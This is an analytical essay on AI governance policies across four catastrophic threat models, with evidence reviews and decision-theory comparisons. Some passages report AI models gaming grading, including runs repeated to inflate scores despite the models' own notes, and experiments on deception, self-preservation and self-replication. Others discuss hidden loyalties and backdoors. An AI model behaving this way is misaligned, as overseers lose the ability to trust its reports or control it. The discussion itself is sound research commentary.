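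Whistleblower protection helps most against power concentration, because a plot to seize power depends on insiders staying silent. It also helps when managers ignore signs of misalignment or drop a safeguard to meet a deadline. It does little about gradual disempowerment, which doesn't depend on secrecy. An employee could reveal something dangerous, such as a way to make a pathogen, so the law should give the strongest protection to people who go to inspectors or legislators. Leicht wants whistleblower protection to cover people on joint projects between AI developers and the military. Without it, they may have no safe way to speak, since revealing classified work can be a crime.

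Whistleblower protection only works if there are employees to report wrongdoing, a weakness that no wording of the law can fix. A chief executive who has replaced most of the research staff with obedient AI has few people left who could report him, so the protection gets weaker as the danger grows.

### Independent evaluation

Outside evaluators can test a model for misalignment, dangerous skills and hidden loyalties, so they help under three of the threat models. They also make it harder for security agencies to claim that no one else understands the technology. Evaluators can do much less about gradual disempowerment, because they can't tell from testing one model what will happen to wages or elections when a million organisations use it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues more generally that safety testing borrowed from fields such as aviation and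 nuclear power assumes that people can specify the risks in advance.

The serious backfire is capture. An auditor whose income depends on the companies it inspects has a reason to be lenient, and a lenient audit can be worse than none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden flaw:

| | Flaws caught | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| No audit, but wary officials run their own checks | 30 | 70 |
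| Good audit | 70 | 30 |
| Captured audit, and officials stop checking | 10 | 90 |

A captured auditor does harm because people trust its certificate. A public body could reduce this danger by assigning auditors to companies, paying the auditors from an industry-wide levy, and sometimes planting a known flaw to see who finds it. Drago and Laine also suggest AI auditors, which could examine confidential material and reveal only their verdict, keeping companies' secrets from rivals. Somebody would still have to check the auditing model for hidden loyalties.

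### The law so far

Three American states have made some of these measures law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protection. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

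The reporting deadlines matter most in a fast takeoff. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve the next one. If a company on that schedule discovered an incident on the first day of the wait, it could start using the model this way before California's deadline for reporting the incident. New York's deadline would give officials about 11 days to react before that use began.

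The penalties are small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company the law covers.

New York's revenue threshold addresses a common objection to such laws, that fixed costs favour big companies, by exempting start-ups below it. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million but only 0.02% of the revenue of one that earned $50 billion. However, the threshold also exempts a laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells nothing. Such a laboratory could keep its best models to itself, a particular worry under both fast takeoff and power concentration.

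California's law is also narrower than the four threat models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An engineered pathogen would qualify, as would many attempts at AI takeover. But an elected leader who slowly removes the checks on his power might never cause such an incident, and an economy that no longer depends on people might not either.

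Congress has not yet passed an equivalent. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

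The bill then stalled. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On 16 September, a bipartisan group of House members urged House leaders to act immediately on AI (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). As of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

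If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the new members to want stricter rules, but any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

A federal law would be most robust if it set a minimum and let states go further. Separate state laws cost companies more, but if one regulator becomes too friendly with the industry, others still receive reports. A weak federal law that replaced the state laws could reduce transparency, for instance by cancelling the Illinois audits before they begin.

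### Security of model weights

Protecting weights from theft keeps capable models away from criminals. In a fast takeoff, it also keeps a careless rival from using stolen weights to speed up its own work, and makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to outside machines. It stops a would-be dictator from stealing a model and training away its refusals. It has little effect on gradual disempowerment.

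But secrecy tends to spread from the weights to everything else about the model, as it does with a national project. Leicht notes that the US government already plans to classify its decisions about which models count as frontier models. Once those decisions are secret, outsiders can hardly audit the process.

Companies can protect a model's weights without hiding facts about the model, partly because weights are such large files. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. If the machines holding them could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying the weights would take 140 days, while sending a memo about a hidden danger would take a fraction of a second. A busy commercial service might need a looser limit because it sends out a lot of text.

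Even well-designed policies leave some conflict between threat models, because a company has a more secure monopoly if nobody can steal its models. Someone who mainly fears the company's own leaders could reasonably think that better security makes things worse, even though theft is a terrible way to spread power, since the thieves may be criminals or a hostile state. Securing model weights therefore helps under every threat model only if outsiders also have legal ways to use and inspect the models.

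### Defences that work whoever has the AI

Other defences don't depend on controlling AI. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that favour the defender, an approach known as defensive acceleration (d/acc). Bernardi and colleagues describe a related idea, societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm an AI capability does once many people have it. Drago and Laine draw on both to propose several layers of protection, none of which has to be perfect.

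In biology, the first layer is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Drago and Laine describe as voluntary and mostly limited to known pathogens. They want AI to estimate whether an unfamiliar sequence could cause a pandemic, and the law to make DNA companies check who their customers are. Monitoring sewage would reveal a fast-spreading new disease. Ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems could slow it, as could triethylene glycol, a vapour that kills airborne germs and is safe to breathe. Vaccines would follow, though clinical trials limit how fast they can arrive.

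If four layers failed independently and each stopped 70% of the attacks that reached it, 0.8% of attacks would get past all four. Real layers would do worse, since an attacker clever enough to evade screening might also choose a disease that existing vaccines don't cover.

In software, Drago and Laine worry most about old code in organisations with little technical skill, especially where it controls physical infrastructure. They suggest using AI to rewrite much of it from scratch. This would help protect against ordinary attackers and leave fewer weaknesses for a misaligned AI or coup plotters to exploit.

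Defences also help indirectly against power concentration, because a government that can stop a pandemic early has less reason to lock AI down, and its citizens have less reason to accept such restrictions. Defences neither help nor hurt much under gradual disempowerment.

These defences can backfire too. Scientists may want to create dangerous viruses to prepare for them, and Drago and Laine would ban such research. Tracking purchases is a form of surveillance, though screening orders placed with DNA companies is far less intrusive than the extreme version Nick Bostrom describes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings.

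Having AI rewrite the world's software is riskier under fast takeoff, because a misaligned model could plant backdoors in thousands of systems at once. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification, would let people accept the code without trusting the model that wrote it. It would not catch a mistake in the specification.

### Hadshar's case for public knowledge

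Rose Hadshar thinks the most robust measures are those that help people understand what is happening. In her interview with Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, she describes how power could become extremely concentrated while elections continue. In her scenario, party officials use biased AI to choose candidates, voters pick whoever promises the best payments, and a few wealthy people decide foreign policy and investment. Citizens might not resist in time, because they could mistake a permanent shift of power for ordinary corruption or be distracted by war and unemployment.

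Hadshar wants public AI tools for fact-checking and forecasting, as well as wider access to frontier AI. Better forecasts would give earlier warning of a takeoff and help people decide which defences against misuse to build first. Journalists with strong AI could trace deals between companies and officials. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend forecasting tools, including conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy. For example, traders might expect wages to make up 45% of national income in 2035 if a tax on automation passes, and 40% if it doesn't. The tax might not cause all of that difference, since a country might be more likely to pass it if wages were holding up anyway.

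Hadshar is more doubtful about measures aimed at particular power grabs, including loyalty audits. She imagines a well-meaning company that secretly builds an off switch into its models in case the government uses them to seize power. Auditors who removed every hidden loyalty would remove this protection too. Government oversight of AI laboratories makes a coup by a company less likely, but may help officials who want to abuse their position. Such measures might only move the risk from one group to another.

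How much this matters depends on how far each risk moves. Suppose a coup by a company and a coup by the government each have a 4% chance. If audits cut the first to 2% and raise the second to 5%, the total falls from 8% to 7% and the audits are worth having. If they raise the second to 6%, the total stays at 8% and the audits achieve nothing. Hadshar's example seems unlikely to justify the larger increase, because a secret switch would serve a plotting chief executive just as well, and a published rule against helping with coups offers some of the same protection without the secrecy. Her point about oversight is stronger, because officials who can inspect and punish a company can also put pressure on it.

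Public-knowledge tools have a similar problem. Hadshar accepts that tools for helping citizens coordinate would also help people planning a coup. Control of a fact-checker that everyone trusts would be valuable. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with the power to decide which AI-driven cultural changes are acceptable would gain great influence over how citizens see the world. Several competing tools with methods anyone can examine would be safer than one official service.

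Access to AI could also weaken the institutions it is meant to strengthen. A court that rents a model from the company it is investigating depends on that company's honesty. If the legislature, the courts and the press all use the same model, one hidden bias affects all of them. They could avoid this by using different suppliers and running some open models on their own machines. Judges and legislators who rely on AI may also gradually hand over their judgement to it, which is part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. This problem is harder to solve. Refusing to use AI would leave them far behind the executive, so they probably have to accept some of this risk and keep people practised at doing the work without it.

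### Redistributing the wealth from AI

Sharing the profits of AI helps under some threat models but not all. It protects people who lose their jobs, lets them keep spending, and may prevent the kind of upheaval that brings a dictator to power. It makes little difference to the risks from misuse or a fast takeoff.

Kulveit and colleagues warn of a rentier state that would be funded by taxes from AI companies and whose citizens would live on its payments. Citizens would lose the claim to representation that paying taxes has given them. In oil-rich rentier states, untaxed citizens take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Redistribution therefore solves the economic problem by making people rely even more on the state.

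Under the power concentration threat model, whoever captured the government could also coerce opponents by threatening to stop their payments, since they would have no wages to fall back on.

But refusing to redistribute would leave people poor as well as powerless, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose progressive taxes on AI revenue. The better question is what people should receive. Drago and Laine suggest either a public fund that owns shares in highly automated companies and must distribute a fixed percentage to citizens, or a constitutional duty to meet basic needs.

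Alaska's experience shows why the legal details matter. The state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017) that the dividend needs a yearly appropriation, like other spending.

Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away than a payment, especially if some were in foreign companies, but their value would still depend on courts enforcing ownership. Redistribution is probably necessary if wages collapse, but it helps under every threat model only if citizens keep some power that doesn't depend on the government's goodwill.

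### Robustness and strength

The policies differ most in how much depends on getting the details right. This ranking starts with the least dependent:

| Policy | What the design has to get right |
|---|---|
| 1. Vaccines, clean air and DNA screening | No creation of new pathogens; narrow limits on surveillance |
| 2. Whistleblower protection | A safe channel that also covers classified work |
| 3. Incident reporting | Short deadlines; punishment for concealment; several recipients |
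| 4. Transparency about capabilities and safety plans | Results without methods; coverage of companies that sell nothing |
| 5. Software repair | Checks that don't rely on trusting the AI that wrote the code |
| 6. Forecasting and fact-checking tools | Several providers and open methods |
| 7. Independent evaluation | Who chooses and pays the auditors |
| 8. Frontier AI for legislatures, courts and journalists | Independent suppliers; people who keep their own judgement |
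| 9. Weight security | Secrecy for the weights only; legal access for outsiders |
| 10. Redistribution | Income that a government can't easily stop |

A policy can be robust and still be too weak. Suppose each of the four threats has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one is about 34%. If a package of robust policies cut each risk by a fifth, that chance would fall to about 28%. That would be a large gain from measures that few people have reason to oppose, but most of the danger would remain.

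The package would also help unevenly. It helps most against misuse, where vaccines and repaired software directly reduce the damage. Against power concentration, it makes plots harder to hide but does not stop a leader who acts openly and controls the army. In a fast takeoff, reports and evaluations mainly provide warning, which is useful only if somebody has the means to slow development. It helps least against gradual disempowerment, because people could follow the whole process in excellent public forecasts and still have no way to make firms or governments need them.

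Robust policies can also make the disputed ones less dangerous. Better vaccines would reduce the harm from releasing a model's weights, and independent evaluators would make a national project harder to abuse. This indirect benefit may be as large as the direct one.

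## How strong is the evidence for each threat model?

Policies that help under every threat model leave much of the danger in place, so governments still have to decide on those that help under one threat model and do harm under another. Those decisions depend on how likely each threat model is. Nobody can measure these probabilities directly, so people estimate them from expert opinion, tests of AI systems, history and economic data.

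### Expert opinion

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had 34 to 163 raters.

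For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with practical countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
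| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics, in which companies or states race for advantage, tied for the highest average severity in the expert survey, at 3.49 out of 5. Power centralisation came fourth at 3.47. On average, the experts expected "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to cut the risk from competition by more than half, but the risk from centralised power by only about two-fifths. One participant's reason was that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. The survey didn't name any specific efforts, so the experts may have pictured different ones.

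These figures can't be used to rank the four threat models. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily (12% to 25% for power centralisation and 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks), and the categories don't match the threat models. "Dangerous capabilities" covers both misuse and misaligned AI, while "power centralisation" includes an unfair distribution of benefits, so its figure reflects worries about inequality as well as coups. Five years is also too short for most of the expected effects of gradual disempowerment to appear.

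The percentages also depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments gave chances of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but were asked about disasters that kill around 800 million people. They also concede that their experts have no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

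Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the reasons behind such opinions. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and early 2026, then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for conflicting premises. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic conflicts concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. On jobs, nearly half concerned forecasts.

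Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Evidence could in principle settle the first question before a disaster, but perhaps not the second.

But the study compares optimists with pessimists. It doesn't compare people who fear misuse with people who fear power concentration, and those two groups may disagree more about values, such as how bad a lasting dictatorship would be compared with a pandemic. Neither study can show who is right.

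### Fast takeoff

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff there for eleven weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

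In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

Other causes could explain some of the acceleration. Before the assessment came out, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have been catching up with rivals or used an unusual amount of compute on one round of training. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, but the acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem before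 answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while even if AI does none of the research.

If METR is right, AI must be helping researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms:

Growth in ability = growth in compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

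If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and experiments on chips. If these matter equally in the usual economic model, tripling algorithmic progress with the same chips takes nine times as much research work. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries have already been made.

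Whether a doubled pace of progress leads to a fast takeoff depends on how much each advance speeds up the next. At twice the old pace, what used to be a year's progress takes six months. If each such step doubles the pace again, the next steps take three months and then six weeks, and an unlimited number of them would fit into a single year. If each step raises the pace by only 10%, the same unlimited series takes five and a half years, and after the first year the pace is only about 2.4 times the old rate. These figures are invented, and physical limits would stop either process, but they show why a small difference in the feedback separates a takeoff within months from one that institutions might have time to handle.

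Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to Sensemaker, Google DeepMind's June report *From AGI to ASI* lists several possible bottlenecks, including shortages of data, chips and energy, and the growing difficulty of research.

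Evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) adds that the company's internal index of ability had risen steadily, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the quality and rapid release of its Gemini 4 models (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He had recently said that AI agents control part of the laboratory's compute and run experiments with it, but that full self-improvement is still far off (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*).

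Both statements could be true if AI does more of the work while the remaining problems get harder. The company also has different incentives in the two settings, since an acceleration could create pressure for stricter precautions when found in a safety report but makes the products look impressive in a newspaper interview. The October report deserves more weight because it is based on measurements, though it is older and covers fewer models.

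Tests of AI on whole research projects count against an imminent takeoff. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, achieving 15% of the paper's gains. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but it had probably memorised the method. In METR's latest tests, models also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). AI can speed up research a lot without being able to choose its direction, but a takeoff without people probably requires both.

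The threat also requires misaligned systems that take control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 experiments on traits such as deception, self-preservation and self-replication. It rates the overall case "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. Most of the experiments suggest danger but use artificial settings, and all concern models from mid-2025 or earlier. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved real companies, but OpenAI's models were trying to do well on a test, not to gain power.

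Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is one expert's judgement, but Owen and Bye saw the behaviour he describes. Both of their models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, even though their working notes indicated that this would inflate the result. This behaviour made the models worse researchers, which slows a takeoff, but it also suggests that faster systems might not be trustworthy.

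### Misuse

Models now have much of the skill that a serious cyberattack requires. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both models took over a simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

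The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company may notice an intruder and disconnect its machines, so the result is strong evidence about the models' skill but weaker evidence about the damage they would do to such a company. The safeguards will matter less once open models catch up, which would happen in 2027 if they stay a few months behind, as they have recently.

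Biological attacks could kill far more people, but the historical record is reassuring. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella, which made 751 people ill but killed no one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI blamed a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

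These attacks were rare partly because few people want to kill at random, and AI doesn't change that. They failed partly because the attackers made technical mistakes, some of which a good adviser might have caught. Aum Shinrikyo is the worrying case because it had everything it needed except competence. If one determined group in twenty now has the necessary skill and AI raises that to five in twenty, successful attacks become five times as common even if no more groups try. The past record therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, but a poor estimate of how many would succeed with AI's help.

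### Power concentration

Control of the best models is already concentrated. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis put models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three places on its index (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes leading AI research as controlled by a handful of big technology corporations, backed by banks, investors and government agencies. The companies also keep stronger models for themselves. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when the data include models the public can't use.

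Checks exist, but the public depends on the companies for much of its information. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document put the figure just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR learned this because Anthropic gave it access, for which the company deserves credit. METR could also disclose that material had been redacted. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that a company risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the danger from automated research was very low. But an evaluator with no legal right to access can lose it after an unwelcome finding.

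All this is evidence of opportunity, and nobody has yet attempted a coup with advanced AI. The motive is common, though. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. Most took place in countries with weaker institutions than the United States, and many failed because soldiers refused to join in. No major army has yet replaced those soldiers with AI, and three leading companies can still watch one another. This threat model therefore combines a well-documented human motive with means that don't fully exist yet. Anyone arguing that AI itself could take over has to establish the motive as well.

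### Gradual disempowerment

If people are losing economic influence, the loss should appear first in employment, where the evidence is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure (Head Topics, November 2026, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*).

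Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) describes a report that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs. AI is a possible cause, but so is a correction after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022.

Even a clear loss of jobs would support only the first step in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They also predict that governments will become less responsive as they need citizens less, and no labour study tests that. Oil states give that prediction some support, although they never had the large, taxpaying middle class of a rich democracy.

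Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out much of how societies behave. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, such as one firm's automation forcing the next to follow, but not feedback that slows it, such as strikes, protest movements and new parties. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI will soon replace most workers could cause a political upheaval before AI replaces them. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

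There are early signs of this resistance. Axios describes how the campaign to slow AI grew from sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres to include founders and chief scientists of the leading laboratories. But resistance works best while strikes and votes still give people leverage, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that leverage to shrink. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth, unnoticed decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that those who resist would win. It rests on historical analogies, which he treats as illustrations.

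### Signs to look for by the end of 2028

| Threat model | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Evaluators at several companies find progress at four times the old rate, without faster growth in compute | AI does most of the research at leading companies, but progress falls back to near the old rate |
| Misuse | Investigators confirm that people with little training used AI to make a dangerous pathogen | Attackers have open models as good as GPT-6 Astra for a year, and serious cyberattacks do not increase |
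| Power concentration | A major state lets AI command armed units with no officer who can refuse an order | Evaluators gain a legal right to examine unreleased models at every leading company and publish their findings |
| Gradual disempowerment | The share of US national income that goes to wages falls by five points while GDP grows | AI takes over much more office work, but the wage share and youth hiring hold steady |

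The thresholds are matters of judgement. Most of the signs are early steps towards a catastrophe, because the absence of the catastrophe itself is very weak evidence about its likelihood. Suppose someone gives 50% credence to a 2% yearly chance of a devastating biological attack and 50% to a 0.2% chance. Two years without an attack would lower their credence in the 2% estimate only to 49%.

### How the threat models are connected

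Evidence for one threat model often changes the probability of another. Suppose someone puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%, and thinks a lasting power grab has a 40% chance with a fast takeoff and a 10% chance without one. The overall chance of a power grab is then

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

If a new report from METR persuades this person that a fast takeoff has a 60% chance, the figure rises to 28%, even though the report doesn't discuss coups. A fast takeoff widens the leader's advantage and leaves courts, legislatures and defenders against misuse less time to react.

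The connection between the threats also affects the total risk. Experts in the Delphi study gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If each chance were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all occurred together or not at all, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn against adding up the figures for this reason. Much of the correlation arises because all four threats grow as AI becomes more capable and would recede if progress stalled.

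Evidence for a fast takeoff should lower the chance that gradual disempowerment finishes first, because if AI goes far beyond human ability within months, firms and governments have little time to gradually stop needing people. But a society that had already handed much of its economy and administration to AI would be easier for a misaligned system to take over.

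## How can one choose when the probabilities are in dispute?

People who have read the same evidence still assign very different probabilities to the four threat models, and some decisions, such as whether a company may publish a model's weights, must be made before they agree. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing in this situation. The rules often lead to different choices, and some don't use probabilities at all.

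An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a government must choose one of three policies for the weights of frontier models. Open release lets developers publish them. Restriction lets only a few vetted organisations hold them. Tiered release has public institutes test each model and then decide how widely its weights may be shared. The table gives the effect of each policy compared with having no policy, in percentage points of catastrophe risk weighted by severity.

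| | Fast takeoff | Misuse | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | −2 | −6 | +5 | +3 |
| Restriction | +2 | +5 | −6 | −3 |
| Tiered release | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

All twelve numbers are illustrative. The +3 for open release under gradual disempowerment is especially debatable, because cheap models also speed up the replacement of workers.

### Expected value

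The oldest rule, which goes back to seventeenth-century mathematicians who studied gambling, is to choose the policy with the highest expected value. The answer depends on the credences:

| Credence in takeoff, misuse, concentration, disempowerment | Open release | Restriction | Tiered release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | −2.1 | +1.4 | +1 |
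| 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 | +2.6 | −3.2 | +1 |

Each policy wins once. The main objection to expected value is that it needs probabilities, and here nobody can show that theirs are right.

The probabilities that equal credences assign depend on how one divides up the possibilities, so equal credences are not a neutral way to settle the dispute. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of guessing the colour of a book about to come off a shelf. Red gets a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten different colours.

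The same thing happens with threat models. Splitting power concentration into coups by companies and coups by governments, and giving each of the five resulting threats a credence of 0.2, raises open release from 0 to +1 and ties it with tiered release. Splitting misuse into biological attacks and cyberattacks instead raises restriction from −0.5 to +0.6. Neither split changes anything about the world, so someone who draws up the list of threats can influence the result without arguing for any probability.

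### Maximin

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. This rule, called maximin because it maximises the minimum result, needs no probabilities. The worst result is −6 for both open release (under misuse) and restriction (under power concentration). The worst result for tiered release is +1, so it is the maximin choice.

The usual objection to maximin, which is where Puppe and Schlag (2006) start, is that it depends only on the payoffs in the state of the world where they are lowest. A policy worth +20 under three threat models and 0 under the fourth would lose to tiered release, even if the fourth threat were extremely unlikely.

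Maximin can also give a different answer when applied to the overall state of the world instead of each policy's effect. Suppose that without any policy, the world would be at −100 under fast takeoff and −20 under each of the other three threat models. Under fast takeoff, open release would then lead to −102, restriction to −98 and tiered release to −99. Fast takeoff is the worst case for all three policies, so maximin picks restriction, and the other threat models don't affect the choice. Puppe and Schlag show that when some states are always worse than all the others, ignoring those bad states is consistent with the axioms that normally justify maximin. Someone who accepts those axioms therefore doesn't have to base the choice on the worst threat model alone.

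### Minimax regret

In 1951 another statistician, Leonard Savage, suggested comparing options by their regret. A policy's regret under a threat model is how much worse it does than the best available policy under that model. Savage's rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret across the threat models is smallest.

| Regret | Fast takeoff | Misuse | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment | Largest |
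|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Restriction | 0 | 0 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Tiered release | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

This rule also selects tiered release, which is never the best policy when one threat model is known to be right, but is never far behind the best. Unlike maximin, the rule's result does not depend on how bad the world is to begin with, because that starting point cancels out when one compares two policies under the same threat model.

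Climate researchers use the rule for a similar problem. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) derives candidate policies from 100 model structures in the published literature and ranks these policies by their largest regret across all 100 structures. Within each structure, it averages over uncertainty about parameters. It would also be sensible in AI policy to use expected value for questions inside a threat model, such as how often safeguards fail, and regret for the choice between threat models.

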